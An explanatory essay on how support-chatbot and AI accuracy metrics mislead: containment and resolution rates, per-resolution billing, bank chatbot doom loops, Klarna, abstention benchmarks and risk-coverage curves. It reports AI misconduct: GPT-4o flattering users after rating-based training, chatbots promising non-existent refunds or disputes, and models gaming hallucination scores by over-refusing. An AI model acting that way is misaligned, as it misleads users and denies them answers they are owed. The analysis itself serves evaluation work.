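The containment rate is the share of conversations that never reach a member of staff. "Deflection rate" usually means about the same thing, though some companies also count people who read a help page and never start a conversation. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the company considers the problem solved, either because the customer said so (a confirmed resolution) or because the customer asked for nothing more (an assumed resolution). Handling time is how long a conversation lasts.

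| Figure | Event logged | Bad outcomes that count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Containment or deflection | No member of staff joined | The customer gave up, believed a wrong answer or couldn't find a way to reach a person |
| Confirmed resolution | The customer said the answer helped | The customer believed a wrong answer or an empty promise |
| Assumed resolution | The customer received an answer and asked for nothing more | The customer gave up, or phoned instead |
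| Handling time | The conversation started and ended | A quick wrong answer, or a customer who gave up early |

Even a customer's confirmation that a problem is solved shows only what the customer believed at the time. Air Canada's chatbot once told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline later had to pay back $880, as Ivanova (2025) recounts in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. A customer who has just been told that a refund is available has good reason to say thank you and leave, whether or not the policy is real.

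### A thousand conversations

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company's AI system. It passes 300 of them to staff and keeps the other 700, so the containment rate is 70%. Of those 700, it solves the problem for 450 and gives 100 a wrong answer, and the other 150 give up. The true resolution rate among contained conversations is 450 out of 700, or 64%.

The company then hides the button for reaching a person, and 200 of the 300 customers who would have gone to staff stay with the AI system. Their problems tend to be harder, so the system solves only 40 of them and answers 40 wrongly, and the other 120 customers drop out. Staff solve 90% of the cases that reach them.

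| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the AI system | 450 | 490 |
| Abandoned | 150 | 270 |
| Wrongly answered | 100 | 140 |
| Passed to staff | 300 | 100 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 90% |
| Solved, among contained conversations | 64% | 54% |
| Solved by the AI system or staff | 720 | 580 |

Containment rises by 20 percentage points, while 140 more customers leave with their problem unsolved. The resolution rate among contained conversations falls because the AI system solves only a fifth of the extra cases. The rate would have risen if the system had solved more than 64% of those cases, which could happen if many customers ask for a person out of habit.

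The figure in the first row also rises, from 450 to 490, so a company that audited every conversation and counted only problems the AI system had really solved would still see an improvement. It would see the loss only if it counted all the problems solved, whoever solved them.

### Paying for each resolution

Some vendors charge per resolution, so the definition of a resolution affects how much customers pay. One of the best known is Fin, which was called Intercom until May 2026. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion and praised its "industry-leading resolution rates". TechTarget's *Salesforce plans to acquire Fin agentic customer service AI* gives an expected closing date between November 2026 and January 2027.

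Fin charges $0.99 for each outcome, at most once per conversation. A customer can confirm a resolution with a reply such as "Ok thanks". If the customer is silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, Fin treats the conversation as resolved and charges the same price. According to its help page, this includes a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves.

The terms also exclude several other failures from billing. Fin doesn't charge if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, because the question doesn't count as an answer. It doesn't charge if it detects frustration and passes the customer to staff, or if the customer asks for a person and gets one. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Fin cancels the charge. The terms don't mention a refund when a customer phones or starts a new conversation instead.

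Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* also describes an exception for customers who ask for a person. If the company has turned on a setting that collects information and the customer goes silent without providing it, the conversation still counts as resolved and Fin charges for it.

In the example with the visible button, Fin could cost up to about $693 for the 700 contained conversations, if every customer received an answer and none came back. That is $1.54 for each of the 450 problems solved. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that at launch in 2023, Fin charged only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked, a much narrower condition than the current terms.

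Charging per resolution gives a vendor a reason to solve problems, which charging per message or per employee doesn't. But the vendor is also paid when a customer doesn't reply and, in most cases, gets nothing for a transfer to staff. Fin partly offsets this by charging for transfers that the client has built into a procedure, though these don't count towards its resolution rate. Verdict's *Salesforce to acquire Fin for $3.6bn to expand AI agent services* gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76%. Fin counts customers who don't reply along with those who confirm a resolution, so that figure doesn't show how many problems were solved.

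Under an earlier definition, Zendesk counted a conversation as resolved if it had been inactive for 72 hours and an AI evaluation found the bot's response relevant, though a relevant response can still be wrong. Zendesk also counted conversations rather than customers, so a customer who tried three times to solve one problem could produce three resolutions.

Zendesk now separates "verified" resolutions from "contained" ones and charges only for the verified kind. However, its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* warns clients that their displayed resolution rate may rise because it now includes both. A client could therefore report a better rate without its AI system solving any more problems.

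### Bank chatbots and access to staff

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, collects customer complaints about "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept repeating itself, and the customer expected a late fee. If that customer never reached staff, the bank's containment rate would have gone up.

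Another customer used a bank's chat service to dispute a transaction and was told that the bank would open a dispute and issue a temporary credit within 48 hours. The following week, neither had appeared. A second chat agent made the same promise, and again nothing happened. Each chat could easily have ended with a confirmed resolution.

Complaints show that these failures happen, but not how often. Many of the chatbots in the 2023 report followed fixed menus and keywords, while today's systems can handle far more. Better systems will fail less often, but a log that records only whether staff joined will still count those failures as successes.

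The UK charity Citizens Advice recently found that 14% of people who dealt with essential services without access to a human adviser gave up, and 44% had delays in solving their problem, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot*. Both figures are self-reported and cover other digital barriers as well as chatbots.

A Consumer Reports memo shows that the CFPB had planned to write rules on doom loops, but the newest requirements come from elsewhere. From January 1, 2027, a California law will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a reasonable effort either to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request or to book a call-back within one business day. In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule requiring a single-step way to reach a person. The rule could cover banks, although National Law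 Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* notes that federal law may override it for some of them. Since July 2026, people in Ireland who buy financial products online or by phone have had a right to speak to a person, as Cox (2026) reports in *Klienti finančních institucí v Irsku získávají právo hovořit s člověkem místo chatbota*.

These rules make it harder to raise containment by hiding the button, but they create a new target. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* describes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that a fixed time limit will push staff to end calls faster to take the next one. The law professor Adam Levitin warns that under New York's proposal, staff who must follow a script or lack authority may not solve the problem either.

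### Klarna's figures and its change of course

In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna published results from the first month of its AI assistant. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the company as a client, lists them:

- 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats
- work equal to that of 700 full-time staff
- customer satisfaction on a par with staff
- 25% fewer repeat inquiries
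- under two minutes to resolve a request, down from 11
- an estimated $40 million improvement in profit for the year

When CBS News asked Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, how the company measured the assistant's success, he began with its two-thirds share of chats, which is a measure of volume. The fall in handling time from 11 minutes to two is hard to interpret, because many customers asked simple questions, such as whether they had paid. If the two-minute figure covers only the assistant's chats and the 11-minute figure covers everything staff used to handle, part of the fall comes from comparing easy questions with a mix of easy and hard ones. The drop in repeat inquiries is the best evidence in the list that the assistant solved problems, since customers whose problems remain tend to come back.

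In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first", though many headlines treated the hiring as a retreat from AI. Later that year the assistant was handling about 1.3 million requests a month, according to Big Technology. Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reports that by November it was doing the work of more than 850 staff and had saved $60 million.

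In early 2026 Siemiatkowski again criticised "too much focus on cost". According to CX Dive, the assistant answers easy questions and people provide what he calls a "VIP experience". He still expects Klarna's total headcount to fall.

Klarna's published figures didn't show lower quality. In 2025 it still reported the same average satisfaction for its AI assistant as for staff, and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. An average can hide poor service on hard problems. If 90 customers out of 100 have easy questions and rate the service 4.5 out of 5, and the other ten rate it 2.5, the average is still 4.3. Siemiatkowski didn't say which figures had misled the company, so this is only one possible explanation, and the case doesn't prove that aiming for containment lowered quality.

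### When users' approval becomes the target

General-purpose chatbots have no support tickets to close, so their developers often ask users to rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating depends on what the user can judge at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and start a business may like an enthusiastic answer but discover a year later that it was bad advice.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

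OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but in its early assessment OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

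User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users seemed to like it. The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on user ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in it.

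In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It kept using ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints about wrong answers are useful evidence in a way that approval of flattering ones is not.

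### Cheap figures and the checks that repair them

Companies have good reasons to use these figures. Software records them for every conversation, and managers can see within hours if a change has broken something. Containment also accurately measures how much work reaches staff, which a company needs to know to plan shifts and budgets. For a question such as "Did I pay?", a contained conversation usually means the problem was solved.

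These figures are also closely tied to cost. The CFPB's report cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. At that rate, hiding the button in the example would save $140 on the 200 extra contained conversations, or $1 for each additional customer left with an unsolved problem. The saving appears in the accounts immediately, but the cost of losing those customers may take months to show.

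The easiest fix is to stop counting a conversation as resolved if the same customer makes contact again within a week, by any channel. Suppose 100 of the 250 customers whose contained conversations failed make contact again, and 20 of the 450 whose problems were solved return with a new question. Removing all 120 leaves 580 apparent successes out of 700, or 83%. That is closer to the true 64% than counting all 700 as solved, but it still counts people who gave up for good and people who haven't yet discovered that their answer was wrong.

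Asking customers directly can catch some unsolved problems. Klarna now surveys people after phone and chat support, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists "Contact Resolution", whether the customer's issue was resolved, separately from satisfaction. But the result depends on who replies. Suppose 450 customers had their problems solved and 250 did not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the survey, 180 will report success and 25 failure, even if everyone answers correctly. The survey would show a resolution rate of 88%, when the actual rate is 64%.

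An audit avoids that bias by choosing conversations at random. If a reviewer checked 200 of the 700 contained conversations and judged each one correctly, the resulting figure would usually be between about 58% and 71%. Fin's clients can draw such a sample from their bills, because they can look up every conversation they were charged for. The reviewer needs access to the customer's account as well as the transcript. In the disputed transaction, the transcript contained a clear promise, but only the account showed that nobody had opened the dispute.

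When a request calls for an action, a company can check its records automatically and count the request as resolved only if, for example, the refund has been paid or the dispute has been opened. This check costs little once it is set up and doesn't depend on the customer's reply. Advice leaves no such record, so conversations that end in advice still need a reviewer who knows the right answer.

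## How metrics that favour accuracy fail, and measures that balance it with coverage

A company that stops trusting completion figures may switch to a measure that penalises errors, such as the hallucination rate or accuracy on attempted tasks, but these can also mislead. In Campbell's example of an employment office, when managers began counting successful placements instead of interviews, staff neglected the applicants who most needed help.

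### Scoring well by hardly answering

The surest way for a model to avoid errors is to decline to answer. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. It must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't get right.

The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. A model with that hallucination rate that got only 5% of the questions right would have a net score of about 4, close to the 4.8 with which Claude 4.1 Opus led the original ranking.

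Leading models show a milder version of the problem. On the newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but three other models have the highest net scores, from 46 to 54. Argon must therefore have answered at most about half of the questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right.

Accuracy on attempts has the same weakness. A system that answers one question in 100 and gets it right scores 100%.

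### Keeping the easy cases

A system can also look accurate because it leaves the hard cases to people. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a medical classifier that classifies the cases it is most confident about and refers the rest. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the classifier's accuracy hard to compare with that of the people who take the referrals.

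Suppose a clinic has 800 clear cases and 200 difficult ones. A program gets 98% of the clear cases and 70% of the difficult ones right, while specialists get 99% and 85% right. If the program takes the clear cases and the specialists take the difficult ones, the program's accuracy is 98% and the specialists' is 85%. The specialists look worse although they are better at both kinds of case. A manager who trusted those figures might give the program some of the difficult cases, which would increase errors.

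Counting errors across all 1,000 cases avoids this mistake. The shared arrangement produces 46 errors, compared with 38 if specialists handled every case and 76 if the program did. The clinic can then decide whether relieving specialists of 800 cases is worth eight more errors.

### Declining questions the system could answer

Abstaining loses a right answer whenever the withheld answer would have been correct. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) measured this loss for a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the facts it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and five of them also on 300 questions with short written answers. The table compares a threshold of 0.9 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning,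 in which the model always answers. The share of right answers under self-questioning is coverage times accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Always answers | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
| | Self-questioning | 78.6% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Short answers | Always answers | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| | Self-questioning | 55.6% | 27.4% | 17.0% |

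Abstention is more worthwhile when the system is often wrong to begin with. On the multiple-choice test, 69% of the abstentions withheld an answer that the model got right under ordinary reasoning. The method gave up about eight right answers in every 100 questions to avoid about four wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if an error does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good. On the short-answer test, it gave up about three right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, which is worthwhile even if an error does only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

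The multiple-choice result may also reflect flaws in the test. Eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 88% and 90% with ordinary reasoning. Models of such different ability rarely score so similarly, so some of the remaining "errors" could be due to mistakes in the answer key.

Over-abstention can be much worse after training. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares ways of teaching a small open model to mark doubtful answers "I don't know". Because the model still writes out each answer, the researchers could check whether the marked ones were right. With an older method, R-Tuning, the model marked 75% of its correct answers to medical questions. The paper's own method reduced this to 22%.

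The share of marked answers that were wrong, 83%, overstates how well R-Tuning worked. The model got about 80% of all the medical questions wrong, so marking answers at random would have done almost as well.

### One penalty for every use

If every error carries the same penalty, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty. AI judges compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences, and the penalties were calculated from these choices. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the model should refuse them. A correct answer or a proper refusal earned one point, and an unnecessary refusal lost two.

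GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of the 20 models, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, so it came 14th on the combined score. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first on that score, answering 62% of the answerable questions correctly and refusing 92% of those it should have refused. Sol did better than Gemini in subjects where errors had minor consequences, and worse where the consequences were serious.

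The models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Half the questions required a refusal, which is probably far more than in ordinary use and favours cautious models. The models' ranking also depended on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It changed little for penalties between half a point and four points, but substantially from 16 points upwards, where models that attempt more questions benefit. The scoring penalties are also uncertain. When 25 people compared a sample of the questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the AI judges' ranking.

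### Wrong answer keys and strict graders

Every measure of accuracy assumes that the grader can recognise a right answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the apparent errors of leading models on six benchmarks. In three benchmarks based on public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only four of the 152 supposed errors they examined to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

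Correcting the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert questions, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on them from 47.3% to 78.7%. Nearly all of that rise came from cutting the number of physics questions from 202 to 116, since the model averaged about 96 right answers before and 91 after. Physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had failed every time in separate runs, so flawed questions that it got credit for could remain. This probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high.

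CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, gives a cleaner comparison. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the problems, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader throughout. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a smaller average rise after corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, of 7 to 10 points across all subjects, and a rise of 30 to 40 points on the flawed questions alone.

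AI judges also tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, an AI judge's verdicts matched people's on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge marked correct answers as wrong in 10.8% of all cases and wrong answers as correct in 0.9%. Accuracy would therefore be 62% by the judge's marks, compared with 72% by people's.

Penalties magnify grading mistakes, because a correct answer that the grader rejects loses its point and also incurs the penalty. If every legal answer counted as an attempt, the net score would be 24% with the judge's grades and 44% with human grades, so an error of about ten points in accuracy would become an error of 20 points in the net score.

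Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested a current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as a judge with access only to a list of reference answers. When asked for a simple verdict, it withheld about 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved and gave wrong answers about 3% of the credit they didn't deserve. The dataset's original labels were also unreliable. An estimated 30% of the answers they marked wrong were factually correct, and the error often arose because the reference list was incomplete or out of date.

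Grading errors can also make a system too cautious. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues used exact matching, which accepts only the reference wording, to choose how to adjust two models' stated confidence. Exact matching rejected 42% of the correct answers, so the adjustments lowered the models' confidence too far. When the systems answered only if their confidence was at least 80%, the adjusted systems gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted systems, and only eight fewer wrong answers. In a repeat with new questions, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

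Adding a second AI judge helps less than it seems. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, finds that its AI judges share about two thirds of their errors. But people disagreed much more often on the answers that divided the judges, so a disagreement between the judges is a good reason to have a person check.

### The objection that people want answers

In 2025 Wei Xing replied to OpenAI's proposals in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Xing argued that users and businesses prefer a system that answers, and that estimating uncertainty takes computation.

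Both points have some merit. ChatGPT users rated the flattering version of GPT-4o well, which suggests that people can prefer a pleasing answer to a careful one. Şenol's method calls a model three or four times per question instead of once, and a company that answers millions of trivial questions would have trouble justifying the expense.

But benchmark questions are unusually hard, so a chatbot that declines half of SimpleQA may still answer nearly everything that most people ask.

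Some signals of uncertainty require little extra computation. Lei and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence improved their combined score in every comparison, by 2.9 to 6.5 points out of 100. In two small open models, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words also helped, and the software already calculates these as the model writes. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed took more computation and helped little or not at all.

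Different uses also need different thresholds. Xing's objection amounts to a claim that refusals have serious drawbacks, which would justify a lower threshold. That is plausible for a casual chatbot but much less so for a system that calculates drug doses. A company can use the same model for both, set a different threshold for each, and pay for extra checks only where an error would be serious.

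### The risk–coverage curve

If a system gives its confidence in each answer, a tester can examine every threshold at once. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two, and so on, up to the full set. A graph of these error rates against coverage is called a risk–coverage curve. The table shows the calculation for an invented test with ten answers.

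| Confidence rank | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The error rate is 20% at 50% coverage, 25% at 80% coverage and 30% at full coverage. This system's confidence is useful because its more confident answers are more often right, but its fourth most confident answer is wrong.

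A tester can compare two systems by their error rates at the same coverage, so that neither gains by answering less. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does this at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, reverses the comparison by setting a maximum error rate and reporting how many cases the system can cover within it. In the table, an error limit of 20% allows seven answers.

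A curve can also show that a threshold gives little control. In Şenol's multiple-choice test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 only lowered coverage from 94.5% to 93.7% and the error rate among answered questions from 11.5% to 11.2%. Most of the change came between 0.8 and 0.9, where coverage fell to 87.6% and the error rate to 10.3%. The models' confidence ratings were bunched together, so most thresholds had nearly the same effect.

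### Weaknesses of the area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better. For the ten answers above, it is the average of the last column, 15.3%. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the area estimates the expected error rate if coverage were picked at random. Few users pick it at random, since they usually know roughly how many cases they can pass on.

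The area also gives too much weight to confident errors. Suppose a second system gets nine of the ten answers right and is most confident about the one it gets wrong. Its error rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and so on down to 10%, and their average is 29.3%. By this measure it is almost twice as bad as the first system, although it makes one error instead of three.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the errors at each step by the total number of questions instead of by the number answered so far. The second system then scores 10% and the first 11%, which is much fairer. On a standard set of small photographs, the usual area measure gave a better score to a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its answers, because the better method had made a few confident errors on images that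 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Faulty answer keys can therefore distort the usual measure in particular. With the new calculation, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets.

Areas from different tests aren't comparable either, because they depend on how often the system is wrong overall. With three errors in ten answers, a random ranking would give an average area of 30% and a perfect ranking 6.5%. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal to rescale the area according to where it falls between these two extremes. On that scale, the first system is 62% of the way from random to perfect.

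Researchers sometimes also omit the range of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier study that reported an area of 0.311 on 300 problems. The earlier study didn't state whether it measured the area only up to 73.7% coverage, and its figures gave conflicting evidence. It reported an area of 0.068 for a perfect ranking, but that area would have been about 0.01 if measured only up to 73.7%. In the ten-answer example, stopping at 50% coverage would reduce the area from 15.3% to 9%.

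### Paired scores

A test that includes unanswerable questions can score answering and abstaining separately, then combine the scores so that success at one can't make up for complete failure at the other. *RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026; not the group that created ImpossibleBench) does this for AI models that watch short videos. Objects move while the camera is pointed elsewhere, so sometimes the right response is that the video doesn't show the answer.

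The benchmark measures accuracy on answerable questions (K) and the abstention rate on unanswerable ones (R), then takes their harmonic mean:

H = 2KR ÷ (K + R).

A model that always answers has R = 0, and one that always abstains has K = 0, so both score zero. Abstaining at random scores at most 26.8%. The results below are averages over seven sets of videos, with H calculated for each set before averaging.

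| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 42.2% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 80.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.7% | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.8% | 25.0% | 35.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate of the 22 models on answerable questions, but its paired score was well below that of GLM-4.1V-9B, which had the highest. Across all the models, rankings by accuracy and by paired score were almost unrelated.

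The paired score gives equal weight to the two abilities, although only 26% of the questions were unanswerable. If each question counted equally, Qwen3.5-9B would make the right choice about 62% of the time and GLM-4.1V-9B about 50%. Whatever its paired score, Qwen is probably the better choice for someone whose questions nearly always have an answer.

Some paired scores can still favour a system that always answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* multiplies a score that rewards "I don't know" on wrong answers by one that penalises it on right answers. A model that never expresses doubt gets the square of its accuracy. On science questions, the ordinarily trained model was 62.7% accurate, so it would score 39.3 out of 100 by that formula, slightly more than the 38.1 scored by the paper's own method.

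### Choosing a threshold and a measure

The best threshold depends on what an error costs, what a missing answer costs and who handles the cases the system declines. Suppose the ten-answer table is typical of a company's work, and the company sends every declined case to an expert who charges $10 per case. The table below shows the total cost for ten cases in three situations.

| Coverage | Errors cost $15 | Errors cost $50 | Errors cost $50, and the expert gets one declined case in five wrong |
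|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $70 | **$70** | $140 |
| 70% | $45 | $80 | **$110** |
| 90% | **$40** | $110 | $120 |
| 100% | $45 | $150 | $150 |

The system should answer nine cases out of ten when errors are cheap, but only three when they are expensive, provided the expert is always right. If the expert gets a fifth of the declined cases wrong, each declined case costs an average of $20 instead of $10, and the system should answer seven out of ten. A company that wrongly assumed its experts were perfect would therefore have the system decline too many cases.

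Ten answers are far too few for a real decision. Even with 200 answers, a measured error rate of 10% could easily be off by four percentage points. The answers should also come from the company's own work, because confidence that is reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

If the company can't put a price on errors, it may still be able to choose a measure that fits its circumstances. If its staff have time for only a fifth of the cases, the company can compare systems by their error rates at 80% coverage. If a contract or regulator limits the error rate, it can compare how many cases each system covers within that limit. A developer whose customers have very different needs should publish the whole curve. A paired score is useful when many questions have no answer.

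Sometimes nobody else handles the cases a system declines. A customer who gets no answer at night may wait until morning with little harm, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may take them anyway. The company then has to find out what people do after the system declines, and include any resulting harm in the penalty for declining.
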